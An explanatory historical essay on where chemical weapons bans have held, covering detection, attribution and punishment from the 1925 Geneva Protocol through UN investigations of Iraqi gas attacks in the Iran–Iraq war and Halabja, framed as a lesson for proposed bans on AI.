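# Visible use and hidden production: where bans on chemical weapons have held, and what follows for bans on AI

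## What a chemical weapon leaves to be seen at each stage

A chemical weapon is a toxic chemical used, or held for use, to kill or harm people. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of such weapons in war but lets states own them. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans their development, production, stockpiling and use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements the convention.

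Under the CWC, as the OPCW explains in *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder keeps it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A list of banned substances would not have been enough, because chemicals like chlorine have both ordinary and military uses. Industry makes more than 60 million tonnes of chlorine a year for ordinary uses, but it was also the agent in the first major chemical attack, in 1915. Chlorine is a choking agent, which irritates the airways and makes the lungs secrete fluid until the victim in effect drowns.

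Mustard, which armies first used in 1917, is an oily blister agent. It attacks the skin, eyes and airways, raises blisters that look like severe burns, and often blinds its victims. It injures many more people than it kills. Nerve agents such as sarin and VX are far deadlier. They block the enzyme that switches off nerve signals, so muscles and glands stay active. The victim's pupils shrink, and the victim sweats and vomits. Higher doses cause seizures and paralysis, including paralysis of the muscle that drives breathing. Sarin disappears from the surroundings fairly quickly, while VX stays for a long time.

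Nerve agents have almost no civilian use, so a trace of sarin in a factory is close to proof of a weapons programme. An investigator who finds a tank of chlorine still has to show what it was for, because chlorine has many civilian uses.

### Before use: development, production and stockpiling

A chemical weapon goes through up to four stages. Development covers research, design and testing. In production, a state or group makes the agent in quantity and fills munitions with it, and in stockpiling it stores them. Use is the release of the agent against people. Before use there are usually no victims, so outsiders have to detect a programme by its side effects.

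*Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), written for the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), describes the side effects that might reveal a chemical weapons programme. During development, an outsider might see tests of munitions and delivery systems. A production plant might have a distinctive layout, with corrosion-resistant equipment and air purification. Its waste might contain the agent or its breakdown products, and its workers, or animals living nearby, might carry biochemical signs of exposure. Ordering and shipping equipment also leaves records, and scientists who know what the work is for sometimes talk about it.

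Almost all of these signs have innocent explanations. OTA's rule was that "intent cannot be inferred directly from capability". Civilian chemical plants use much of the same equipment as a weapons plant, and they outnumber nuclear facilities by hundreds to one. In 1993 there was also no highly reliable way to detect agent production from outside a plant. Better sensors could ease that problem, but a dual-use plant would be just as ambiguous. Nuclear programmes leave clearer signs than chemical ones, yet Western intelligence agencies did not notice one of Iraq's uranium enrichment programmes until after the Gulf War of 1991.

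The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined the same issues while the Senate was considering whether to ratify the CWC. In *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994), the committee largely accepted the judgment of US intelligence analysts, who had little confidence that they could detect forbidden activity. The analysts cited the number of chemical sites around the world, their legitimate commercial uses and the ease of concealment.

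Outsiders can detect a large programme more easily than a small one. The US arms control agency argued that large and systematic violations would probably surface over time, and that a state could hardly hide a programme on the Soviet scale completely. The committee did not find this very reassuring. The Soviet stockpile came to at least 40,000 tonnes of agent, but a state that meant only to fight its neighbours might need 100 tonnes or less. Stockpiling worried the committee most, because a state that already has the weapons needs little more than somewhere to keep them. The committee judged that keeping an undeclared stockpile was probably the easiest significant violation to commit.

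Inspectors who had worked in Iraq were more hopeful. Lieutenant Colonel Karen Jansen, who led a UN inspection team there after the war, said inspectors had found machinery for making chemical bomb casings in a sugar factory in Mosul. She argued that trained people can tell when something at a site is wrong, even if they never find conclusive proof. But this works only if someone first suspects the right site and inspectors get there.

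### After use

An attack leaves evidence that the earlier stages do not: casualties with recognisable symptoms, doctors who treated them, residues in soil and clothing, munition fragments and, in recent wars, phone footage. Some of this evidence lasts longer than one might expect.

*Fatal sarin poisoning in Syria 2013* (John, van der Schans and colleagues, 2017) describes a woman in the town of Saraqeb who fell ill on 29 April 2013, during the Syrian civil war, with shrunken pupils and other signs of nerve agent poisoning. She died within a day. Tissue was not taken from her body for a UN investigation until several weeks later. The OPCW sent samples of blood, hair and organs to two laboratories, one in Germany and one in the Netherlands, and told neither about the other so that their analyses would be independent.

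Sarin is too reactive to survive in the body, so both laboratories searched for what it turns into. Part of it reacts with water to form an acid that dissolves in the body's fluids. Another part bonds to proteins in the blood and leaves a chemical tag that lasts until the body replaces the protein. For albumin, the most common of these proteins, John and colleagues give a half-life of about 21 days, so a survivor would still carry roughly an eighth of the tagged albumin after nine weeks. The laboratories found both kinds of trace, which together gave the first laboratory proof of sarin use in the war. A few close chemical relatives of sarin leave the same tags, so the method cannot rule them out, but all of them belong to the CWC's most tightly controlled class.

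Mustard leaves similar traces. *Alkylated albumin-derived dipeptide C(-HETE)P derivatized by propionic anhydride as a biomarker* reports that one of mustard's breakdown products stays detectable in urine for up to a week, while the tag it leaves on albumin, a blood protein, has a half-life of 22 days.

The Senate committee thought that investigators who could reach the site and the victims should be able to determine whether an attack had taken place. It noted that the CWC gives them freer access after an alleged attack than at a suspected factory. However, a tagged protein identifies only the poison, not the person who ordered the attack.

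### Detection, attribution and response

Detection means establishing that a breach took place. Attribution means establishing who committed it, and response is whatever other states then do to the culprit. Proof of an attack does not by itself identify the attacker or lead to a penalty, though people often treat the three tasks as one.

The American strategist Fred Iklé treated detecting a violation and responding to it as separate problems. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not stop a potential violator who expects to gain more from the breach than he loses by its consequences. He returned to the problem of response the next year in an article titled "After Detection—What?", and Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, reconsidered it for a world with many more treaties. Iklé was thinking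 mainly of a ban on nuclear tests, which only a handful of states could have broken, so there would have been few suspects once a test was detected.

Working out who is responsible for a chemical weapon can be a large task in itself, and how hard it is depends on the stage. A secret factory stands on somebody's territory, so whoever finds it usually knows whose it is. After an attack in a war with several armed parties, investigators may have ample proof that poison was used while two sides blame each other for using it.

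The tasks also interfere with one another. In the "Yellow Rain" affair of the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Many allies did not believe it and, Roberts writes, came away doubting that Washington could handle evidence reliably. Another reason he gives for such doubts is that governments must find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in penalties. A state that does not feel threatened by a violation on another continent also has little reason to help punish it.

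### When the prospect of punishment deters

A simple condition connects the three tasks. A calculating violator holds back when

p(detected) × p(attributed) × p(punished) × cost > gain

Here p is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the previous step did. For example, p(attributed) is the chance that investigators name the culprit once they know of the breach. "Cost" is the harm the punishment does to the violator. The figures below use a gain of 10 and a cost of 50. They are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

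| Breach | p(detected) | p(attributed) | p(punished) | Expected cost | Deterrence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.75 | No |
| Hidden production | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | about 2.4 | No |
| Use, with punishment more likely | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 11.9 | Yes |

In this example, the ban on use fails to deter even though detection is nearly certain, because punishment is too unlikely. With a 0.2 chance of punishment, even perfect detection and attribution would raise the expected penalty only to 10, which equals the gain. Raising the chance of punishment to 0.5 is enough to deter use.

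Deterrence fails for hidden production for another reason, which is that nine violators in ten are never detected. Even if attribution and punishment were certain, the expected penalty would be only 5. Keeping the table's other figures, the chance of detection would have to rise from 0.1 to above 0.42, or the penalty would have to more than quadruple, for deterrence to work.

In practice, those two remedies may not be equally effective. Under the formula, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection. But the criminologist Daniel Nagin, drawing on reviews of research on crime, concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters offenders more effectively than the severity of the punishment. This finding may not apply to governments. If it does, harsher penalties for secret factories would deter less than the formula predicts.

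The size of the penalty also matters. Iklé distinguished a response that merely restores the military balance from one that leaves the violator worse off than before. If the response only cancels the violator's gain, any chance of escaping it puts the violator ahead on average. Iklé summarized the violator's position as "Heads you lose, tails we're even." The Senate committee had a similar worry about the CWC. A member that breaks the treaty can lose rights under it, such as its vote, but the committee doubted that this would stop a state that believed it needed chemical weapons. Economic sanctions and political isolation seemed more relevant, but they depend on other governments' willingness to act.

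The committee wrote in 1994 that the CWC might fail to deter the states most committed to having chemical weapons, but would probably do better at deterring the use of these weapons.

### The counting problem

Historians running any such test can count only the hidden breaches that came to light. Suppose, again for illustration, that outsiders have uncovered five secret programmes. If they find one programme in two, then ten existed. If they find one in twenty, there were a hundred. The historical record would be the same in both cases, so historians can conclude from it that there were at least five programmes, but they cannot work out the rate of hidden breach.

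The discovered programmes are also not a representative sample. Large programmes are more likely to be discovered than small ones, and some are discovered only because the state that ran them loses a war. Even after a defeat, the count may remain incomplete. UN inspectors in Iraq could take photographs and samples and read documents on site without restriction, which is far more than the CWC allows. US intelligence analysts still thought further inspections were unlikely to produce an accurate account of Iraq's chemical weapons. The count is least complete for the most recent years, because if a programme that began in 2015 takes thirty years to be discovered, it will be missing from every count until 2045.

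Attacks are easier to count, though some may be missed because a doctor mistakes a single poisoning for illness or investigators never reach a remote village. "The ban held" therefore means different things at different stages. For use, it means that few attacks took place, apart from some that escaped notice. For production or stockpiling, it can mean only that nobody found a violation, which we would expect whether states obeyed or hid their weapons well. So if we know of many attacks and few factories, that is no evidence that states respected the ban on factories more than the ban on attacks.

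For breaches discovered since 1925, the record can still show what the violator did, who noticed, and how long it took to name the culprit. Lawmakers and campaigners now face a related choice over artificial intelligence, since some proposals would ban certain uses of a system and others would ban building certain systems at all. Has the ban on chemical weapons held better at the stage outsiders can see, and if so, is visibility the reason?

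## 1925 to 1979: a ban on use while stockpiles stayed legal

For most of the twentieth century, international law forbade only use, the last of the four stages. The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925 and in force since 1928, bans its parties from using "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" or germ weapons in war. A party could still develop, make and store as much gas as it liked, and nobody was responsible for checking whether it complied with the ban.

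*The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) explains that the parties accepted the ban on use only "as between themselves", so the protocol worked like a contract. It did not protect colonies, rebel movements or countries that had not joined. If one party used gas, its victim could lawfully reply with gas. Many governments spelled this out in reservations when they joined, declaring that the protocol bound them only towards other parties and would cease to bind them towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) therefore describes the protocol as a no-first-use agreement.

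The Geneva Protocol set no penalty for breaking it, so states relied on the threat of retaliation. A state that has promised only not to use chemical weapons first has good reason to keep a stockpile, because the threat of replying in kind deters its enemy from using them first.

### Why the negotiators left production alone

The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, considered the problem of poison gas in 1920 at Britain's request. Its military advisers said that gas was cruel, but no crueller than some other weapons if armies used it only against soldiers. They thought that limits on peacetime production would not restrict use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The French delegate René Viviani argued that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be harder than stopping the manufacture of guns.

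Experts at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 reached similar conclusions. According to their memorandum, which Zanders quotes, governments could not prohibit, restrict or supervise research that might discover new war gases. They also could not restrict the manufacture of particular gases, because several had large and growing civilian uses. Some members thought that laws might cap the quantities, but most considered even that impractical. The experts would have banned the use of gas only against cities and other large groups of civilians.

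The American delegation overrode them and secured a ban on all use in war. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the other delegates accepted the ban partly because they thought it mattered little, since they could still prepare for gas warfare. The treaty never came into force because France objected to its submarine rules and refused to ratify it, but the Geneva Protocol reused much of its wording on gas.

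The League of Nations had considered openness as a substitute for control. Lord Robert Cecil, one of its main architects, proposed that scientists publish their discoveries about poison gas, so that no country could gain from keeping one secret. The League's committee on intellectual cooperation replied that it knew of no way to persuade scientists to do so. A 1924 report that the League never officially released then described the danger Cecil had in mind, which was that a hostile neighbour with a large chemical industry could do its research in secret, make the agent in any of its chemical works and attack without warning.

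The protocol left production legal for reasons besides the difficulty of checking. The 1925 conference met to regulate the arms trade, and the United States first proposed a ban on exporting war gases. Delegates had no good way of telling these gases from industrial chemicals. They also objected that an export ban would leave countries without a chemical industry vulnerable to countries that had one. A ban on production might have answered that objection, but the conference had no mandate to negotiate disarmament and Soviet Russia was not there, so delegates were left with a ban on use.

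Germany was an exception, because the 1919 Treaty of Versailles forbade it to possess, make or import chemical weapons. According to HistClo's *Poison Gas in World War II*, an amateur history, the Germans secretly worked on such weapons in the Soviet Union. Hitler openly repudiated the treaty's military clauses in 1935.

### Attacks on people who could not reply in kind

Italy used gas against Ethiopia during its invasion of 1935–36, although both countries had joined the protocol. The Emperor, Haile Selassie, described the attacks to the League of Nations in person in June 1936. They were easy to attribute because only Italy had an air force capable of them. The League's response was still weak. It had imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion itself, and it lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had won.

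Price and Tannenwald point out that the Italians defended their use of gas by claiming that Ethiopia was "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation", not by calling gas a humane weapon, as Germany had done in the First World War. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas against Chinese forces in the war that began in 1937.

Egypt's gas attacks in Yemen took longer to establish. Egyptian forces intervened in the Yemeni civil war on the republican side, and from 1963 there were reports that their aircraft were dropping gas on royalist villages. Egypt denied the reports, the villages were remote, and the UN had no standing procedure for investigating such allegations until the 1980s. In 1967 delegates of the International Committee of the Red Cross reached a village soon after a raid and reported evidence of poison gas. Egypt was a party to the protocol but Yemen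 was not, so on a strict reading the protocol did not cover the attacks.

So even with a ban on use, the most visible stage, four years of dispute could still pass between the first reports and a credible finding. Open use also went unpunished when the victim was weak. Neither the Ethiopians nor the Yemeni royalists had gas of their own, and China could not retaliate on anything near Japan's scale.

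### Tabun

While armies in Europe refrained from using gas, Germany produced tabun, the first nerve agent that any state made as a weapon. A manager of IG Farben, the German chemical company, later testified at Nuremberg that the army high command had ordered a tabun plant on 7 September 1939, a week into the war. In his testimony, which the Mazal Library reproduces, he dated the plan to build it at Dyhernfurth, now in Poland, to that December.

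Germany began producing tabun at Dyhernfurth in 1942, and concentration camp prisoners filled the bombs and shells, according to WW2 Aerial Recon Studies' *The Dyhernfurth Chemical Weapons Plant, Poland*. By mid-1943, Germany had thousands of tons of tabun in munitions at storage sites around the country, according to the chemist Dinan (2015). The Allies had no hint then that tabun existed, and they did not grasp what Germany had until 1945. The military history site Weapons and Warfare estimates that 12,000 tons were discovered at the end of the war, more than a hundred times what the US Senate committee later thought a state might need against its neighbours.

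The German programme stayed secret for more than five years, even though it involved an army, a major company and a camp of forced labourers, and large programmes are supposed to be easier to detect than small ones. The war helps to explain this, because no inspector could enter Germany and workers could not easily talk to foreigners.

Making tabun was legal under the Geneva Protocol, which did not ban production. The case therefore cannot show that a state is more likely to break a ban on production than a ban on use, but it does show how much a ban on production could have missed. After the war, the Soviet Union and the United States also lawfully built their own stockpiles of nerve agents.

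### Why armies held back in the Second World War

None of the main powers in Europe used gas as a battlefield weapon between 1939 and 1945, though Nazi Germany murdered more than a million people with gas in its extermination camps. The absence of gas warfare surprised many people, who had expected gas bombs on cities from the first days of the war.

The most common explanation is fear of retaliation. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a book by the historian Marion Girard Dorsey, says that Allied use of gas would always depend on whether the enemy used it first, and that the Axis powers knew the Allies had gas. This fits the condition for deterrence set out earlier. In a war between two well-armed sides, a gassed army knows at once who attacked it and can retaliate itself, whereas Ethiopia had to wait for distant governments to agree on sanctions.

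Fear of retaliation also explains why Japan used gas in China but not against the Americans. It may also explain why Germany never used its nerve agents. HistClo, citing Tucker, reports that German intelligence wrongly believed that the United States and the Soviet Union had similar weapons. If so, Germany was deterred partly by a stockpile that did not exist. Because chemical programmes were secret, Germany did not know it had an advantage, and an honest exchange of information might have made the war more dangerous. Secrecy also meant that Germany's nerve agent tabun could not deter the Allies, who did not know about it.

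Fear of retaliation does not explain every case. Price and Tannenwald list wars in which states refrained from using gas although the enemy could not have replied in kind, including the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War and the French war in Indochina. Their best-known example is the Pacific, where the United States did not use gas even though it would have been very effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels. They say there was no threat of retaliation there. This slightly overstates the case, since Japan had gas and was using it in China, but Japan could hardly have gassed American cities.

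In *Cooperation under Fire*, Legro (1995) uses German, British, American and Soviet documents to argue that military cultures, meaning organisations' settled beliefs about how to fight, shaped what states wanted and whether restraint survived. An army that believes in fast-moving attack may see gas as slowing its own advance, and so neither train for gas warfare nor press for it. In a later chapter, *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, Legro (2000) adds more practical reasons for Germany's restraint. Many of its newest agents were not ready for delivery when the war began, its early victories came without gas, and raw materials were growing scarce.

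This explanation fits the first years of the war, when Germany was winning, better than the later ones. According to *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas But Hitler Was Afraid to Use It*, senior officers pressed Hitler to use sarin, but he declined. Some historians connect his refusal with his service as a soldier in the First World War, though this is hard to test. Culture alone also cannot explain Japan's conduct, because its army had the same traditions whether it was fighting Chinese or American troops.

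A third explanation is that gas had become taboo. Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* traces the moral arguments against gas from the Hague conferences at the turn of the century to the CWC. He and Tannenwald stress that much of this history was accidental. The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned asphyxiating shells before anyone had developed them, and delegates agreed to it largely because they thought it unimportant. After the First World War, chemical companies and gas warfare departments exaggerated the horrors of future gas attacks to win tariffs and budgets, but the public fear they created strengthened the case for a ban.

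The taboo was still open to challenge in the 1920s. When the US Senate debated the protocol, Senator David Reed argued that blinding an enemy for an hour was kinder than stabbing him or blowing him up. Price and Tannenwald find that such arguments later disappeared, and that even states which used gas did not revive them. In an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price said that those who refused to admit using gas had, in a curious way, reinforced the idea that its use was aberrant. But denial is ambiguous evidence of a taboo, because a government with no moral scruples would also deny an attack if admitting it might bring sanctions.

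The taboo and fear of retaliation are hard to separate as explanations because they mostly predict the same behaviour in this period. The peoples whom European governments called uncivilised were usually also the ones without gas. Fear of retaliation seems to explain best who was attacked and who was not. The taboo is more useful for explaining restraint towards enemies who could not reply. It also helps explain why governments dreaded gas more than firebombing, which they both suffered and inflicted, a difference that fear of retaliation leaves unexplained. Military unreadiness is probably not a wholly separate cause either. Price and Tannenwald argue that armies were unprepared for gas warfare partly because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming an ordinary weapon.

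### "No gas" and "some gas"

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how enemies who can barely communicate agree on any limit. He thought the Geneva Protocol only partly explained why nobody used gas in Europe. It offered both sides a rule they could keep if they wished, and the threat of reprisal gave them a reason to keep it.

Schelling argues that the rule worked because it was so simple. The two sides might have adopted other limits: gas only against soldiers, only for defending forces, only in shells, or only after a warning. Some of these might have made sense, but each raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances, and enemies cannot negotiate such details in the middle of a war. Each side has to guess which rule the other will recognise, and a failed first attempt may ruin the chance of any limit. "No gas" is the obvious guess, because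 once some gas is allowed, no particular amount stands out as the place to stop.

This argument is about how clear a rule is, which is different from how easily others can see a breach. A ban on storing nerve agents is just as clear as a ban on using gas, since a single stored shell of tabun would break it. But the Allies could not have held Germany to such a ban in 1943, because they did not know what was in the warehouses. A rule against bombing civilians is less clear, even though everyone can see the bombs fall, because the attacker can say he was aiming at the factory next door.

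Schelling's kind of bargain needs a clear line, so that both sides know what they have agreed to, and visible breaches, so that they know when to retaliate. He could take visibility for granted because he was writing about the conduct of war, where soldiers usually know when they have been gassed. Breaches of a ban on possession may not be visible. A clear line was also hard to draw for chemicals with civilian uses, such as chlorine, until League committees developed the general purpose criterion after 1925.

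## 1980 to 1988: gas attacks in the Iran–Iraq war and the first UN investigations

Schelling assumed that soldiers know when they have been gassed, and in the Iran–Iraq war they did. Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. When the Iranians drove the invaders back and began crossing the border themselves, Iraq started using mustard gas and then nerve agents. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. Unlike the Yemeni royalists, Iran had hospitals, a diplomatic service and a seat at the United Nations, and it used all three to make the attacks known. In March 1984, UN specialists examined an unexploded bomb, and their report was before the Security Council less than two weeks later. Iraq continued to use gas for more than four years after that.

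### From the first complaint to the first team

Iran first complained to the UN on 3 November 1983. The Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, consulted Iraq. Iraq did not want a separate inquiry and replied that the UN should carry out the whole of a recent Security Council resolution on ending attacks on civilian targets. Months of correspondence followed.

Iran flew some of its wounded to European hospitals, where few doctors had seen such injuries. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI counted claims of at least 14 attacks and more than 2,200 wounded in Iran's official statements covering 31 days in early 1984. In March, Pérez de Cuéllar sent a team on his own authority, citing the "moral responsibilities vested in his office".

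The United Nations' *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984) describes the team's visit to Iran from 13 to 19 March. Its four members were a Swedish chemist, a Spanish army doctor, an Australian defence scientist and a Swiss colonel who headed his country's defence against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

On 14 March the specialists visited two places near the front. At Shatt-e-Ali they examined seven damaged bombs, all empty. At Hoor-ul-Huwaizeh, which Iran said Iraqi aircraft had attacked the day before, they found two damaged bombs and one unexploded bomb that was leaking. Iranian volunteers removed its fuse and drew off a dark, oily liquid while the specialists watched. All the bombs were of the same type, built to carry liquid. The writing on the fuses was in Spanish, so it did not directly show who had dropped the bombs.

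The specialists carried one sample to Sweden's National Defence Research Institute in Umeå and another to the Swiss defence laboratory in Spiez. Both laboratories found mustard, though they differed somewhat on its purity. They also looked for mycotoxins, the mould poisons at issue in the "Yellow Rain" affair, and found none.

The Spanish doctor, Manuel Dominguez, examined 37 patients in hospital and four men with milder injuries. Most had the inflamed eyes, darkened skin and large blisters that mustard gas causes. One had so few white blood cells that he could hardly resist infection, and he died the night after the examination. Dominguez also saw a dozen bodies, half of which had come back from hospitals in Stockholm and Vienna.

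As the team was preparing to leave, Iran asked it to look at new evidence. More than 40 men were in an infirmary at Ahvaz after an alleged attack on 17 March. Dominguez had time to examine six of them. They were sweating and trembling, some had pinpoint pupils, and tests on two showed very low levels of the enzyme that nerve agents block. Both laboratories identified a second liquid as tabun.

Unlike the evidence for mustard, the evidence for tabun had a gap, because the specialists never saw the bomb from which the liquid was said to have come. When they asked for fragments, the Iranians said there was not enough time to fetch them. The patients' symptoms and blood tests also indicated this kind of poison, however, and Iran would have found those much harder to fake than a sample of liquid.

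The specialists reported on 21 March, eight days after the attack at Hoor-ul-Huwaizeh. They concluded unanimously that aircraft bombs had released mustard and tabun in the places they had inspected, but did not say whose bombs they were. Pérez de Cuéllar had asked them whether anyone had used chemical weapons, of what type and to what extent, and they felt unable to determine the extent in the time they had. SIPRI considered the attack of 13 March conclusively verified, and thought that the team's evidence substantially supported Iran's claims about at least six others.

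### How long it took to name Iraq

The UN Security Council took up the report at its *2524th Meeting* (1984) on 30 March, and its president condemned the use of chemical weapons without saying who had used them. According to the Permanent Mission of Iran to the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 July 2002 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2002), Iraq had kept the specialists off its territory and suggested that Iran was fabricating evidence to excuse its defeats. The letter presents Iran's case against Iraq, but much of it is quoted from UN documents.

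A year later Pérez de Cuéllar sent Dominguez to see Iranian patients in Ghent, Recklinghausen and London. *Medical expert reports use of chemical weapons in Iran-Iraq war* gives his finding that mustard gas had injured them in March 1985, possibly along with hydrogen cyanide. Most of the patients said aircraft had dropped the bombs. This time the Council's statement identified the victims as Iranian soldiers, which left little doubt about the attacker, but it still did not name Iraq.

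The four specialists returned to Iran from 26 February to 3 March 1986. *Iraqi use of chemical weapons 'on many occasions' asserted by specialists* records their unanimous conclusion that March that Iraqi forces had used mainly mustard gas and sometimes nerve gas, on a larger scale than before. According to an addendum to the United Nations' *Report of the Mission Dispatched by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1986), Dominguez later reviewed a Ghent laboratory's tests on samples from Iranian patients in Vienna. The Security Council named Iraq as the user of chemical weapons on 21 March, more than 28 months after Iran's first complaint.

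| Date | Form | What the Council said about chemical weapons | Did it name Iraq as the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 1984 | President's statement | Strongly condemned the use that the specialists had reported | No |
| 25 April 1985 | President's statement | Was "appalled" at their use against Iranian soldiers | No |
| 21 March 1986 | President's statement | Strongly condemned continued use by Iraqi forces as a clear violation of the Geneva Protocol | Yes |
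| 14 May 1987 | President's statement | Was "deeply dismayed" at repeated use by Iraqi forces | Yes |
| 20 July 1987 | Resolution 598 | Deplored use contrary to the protocol | No |
| 9 May 1988 | Resolution 612 | Condemned continued use and expected both sides to refrain | No |
| 26 August 1988 | Resolution 620 | Condemned use in the conflict "resolutely" | No |

These three resolutions carried more formal weight than a statement by the Council's president, but none named the side that had used chemical weapons. The Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1986) was the first text to name Iraq, but it also condemned the prolongation of the war and noted Iraq's willingness to stop fighting. Because Iran was refusing a ceasefire, the Council was in effect criticising both governments.

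The specialists returned to Iran in April 1987, and Iraq also let them in for the first time. The United Nations' *Nota del Secretario General* (1987) reports that they saw fewer and less serious casualties in Iran than the year before, but many were now civilians. Five of these civilians worked at a waterworks near Khorramshahr, where a helicopter had fired eight rockets that injured about 100 people and killed 15. In a Tehran hospital, the team saw a four-year-old girl with mustard gas injuries less than two hours before she died.

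The team also had more trouble with its evidence than in 1984. By the time it reached the front, the agents had evaporated or broken down, and temperatures of 35 to 38 degrees had sped this up. Bad weather and fighting kept it away from part of the north-western front. In Iraq it examined eight survivors and three bodies and found signs of mustard and phosgene, a choking agent, according to the database Fenix Insight. Soil from around Basra contained mustard, but the team found no bomb fragments or craters with traces of an agent. So it could say that gas had injured Iraqi soldiers but not whose gas it was, since an army that fires gas at close quarters can injure its own men.

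The chronology CBW Events records a rumour that the team also met Iraqi Kurds injured by Iraqi gas, but left them out of its report because its task was to investigate only the war between the two states. If the rumour is true, then a year before Halabja the team had found evidence that the Iraqi government was gassing its own citizens.

The specialists told Pérez de Cuéllar that they could do little more by technical means to stop the attacks, and that only concerted political action might succeed.

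### Halabja

Iranian troops held Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq close to the Iranian border, when Iraqi aircraft bombed it with gas on 16 March 1988. Iran took foreign journalists there within days. Patrick Tyler of the *Washington Post*, whose reports Iran's letter quotes at length, saw more than 100 bodies of women, children and old men still lying in the streets. Survivors told him that a plane had dropped the gas after the Iraqi ground troops had left.

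Tyler wrote of hundreds and perhaps thousands of dead. Iran reported about 5,000 killed and more than 7,000 injured, and most later estimates put the deaths between 3,200 and 5,000. Many residents had fled before or during the attack, so nobody could count the dead by simply comparing the survivors with the old population.

The UN sent one doctor, Dominguez, to examine victims. According to the United Nations' *Rapport de la mission envoyée par le Secrétaire général* (1988), he was in Iran from 28 to 31 March and examined or observed 66 patients, most of them more than six days after the attacks. Mustard had injured 62 of them, and the other four, including two who had been at Halabja, had signs of nerve agent poisoning. Dominguez visited two Iranian villages but not Halabja itself, and he had no weapons expert with him to look for munitions. After Iraq accused Iran of gassing Iraqi troops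 near Halabja, he flew to Baghdad to examine them as well. He confirmed victims in both countries, but his report could not establish who had attacked Halabja.

By then some American officials were accusing Iran. A briefing by the disarmament website The Trench (2018) quotes a US Defense Intelligence Agency text of 23 March, which attributed most of the casualties at Halabja to cyanogen chloride. The agency's text said that Iraq had never used this agent and that Iran had shown interest in it. A State Department spokesman publicly accused Iran the same day.

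This was weak evidence of who had attacked a distant town, because investigators could not reliably establish cyanide exposure even in soldiers on the spot. According to The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*, reports of cyanide went back at least to 1986, when the Iranians accused Iraq of using it. The UN specialists could not confirm those reports because casualties either died quickly or lost their symptoms before reaching an infirmary. Some medical records showed only that a man had been treated in the belief that he had breathed cyanide.

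Iran replied that it would hardly have gassed a town that its own troops held and whose people opposed the government in Baghdad. Iran was an interested party, but its argument is hard to rebut and agrees with the survivors' accounts. Two captured Iraqi officers also said that they had seen Iraqi planes drop the bombs, though at a news conference arranged by their captors. In January 2010, nearly 22 years after the attack, an Iraqi court convicted Ali Hassan al-Majid, who had commanded the campaign against the Kurds, of ordering it.

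### What governments knew, and why they did so little

Outside governments had better information than the UN. Smithsonian Magazine's *The U.S. Knew Iraq Was Using Chemical Weapons, Helped Out Anyway* describes a 2013 *Foreign Policy* account based on CIA documents declassified from 2007 onwards and interviews with former officers. GBH's *New Details On How U.S. Helped Saddam As He Gassed Iran* (2013) reports that the documents show US officials had known about Iraq's gas attacks for several years by 1988, when they gave Iraq the location of Iranian troops who were about to exploit a gap in Iraq's defences. Early that year, Iraq used mustard gas and sarin before four offensives that relied on American imagery and maps.

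Nelson, in *Foreign Policy magazine says US 'helped Saddam as he gassed Iran'*, objected that the documents show only that Washington helped Iraq's defences while Iraq was using gas, not that it helped with the gas attacks. The distinction matters for judging American guilt, but much less for explaining the weak response, because on either reading officials knew about the gas and kept helping Iraq.

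Doubt about the evidence therefore cannot explain why the Council said less about Iraq in its resolutions of 1987 and 1988 than its president had in a 1986 statement. It might explain the Council's caution in 1984, when the specialists had visited only one side and had not named a user.

A better explanation is that many governments feared an Iranian victory more than they minded the gas. The Reagan administration wanted Iraq to win. In its letter, Iran complained of "political expediency" in the Council and said that some members were preparing an arms embargo against Iran, which a finding against Iraq would have undermined. Iran had an obvious motive to see it that way, but the American files also suggest this. Because the Geneva Protocol contained no penalties, members did not have to openly refuse to impose any. Iran also had little gas of its own to retaliate with.

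Iraq seems to have understood this. In April 1985 it told the Council that it would use "all means available to it" if Iran attacked again. After the Council named it in 1986, its foreign minister complained about attention to "secondary issues". In July 1988 a two-man UN mission reported that the attacks on Iranian forces had become heavier and more frequent. Detection and attribution had become likely, but punishment, which is also part of the deterrence condition set out at the start, had not.

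That month Iraq in turn accused Iran of using gas. The United Nations' second *Rapport de la mission envoyée par le Secrétaire général* (1988), dated 25 July, describes how Iraq showed a UN team nine patients and some grenades that it said it had captured from Iranian forces. The patients had slight mustard injuries, and some of the grenades were rusty. A detector reacted to the crates, but the laboratory could not confirm any warfare agent in the liquid from a grenade. The team did not conclude that Iran had used gas.

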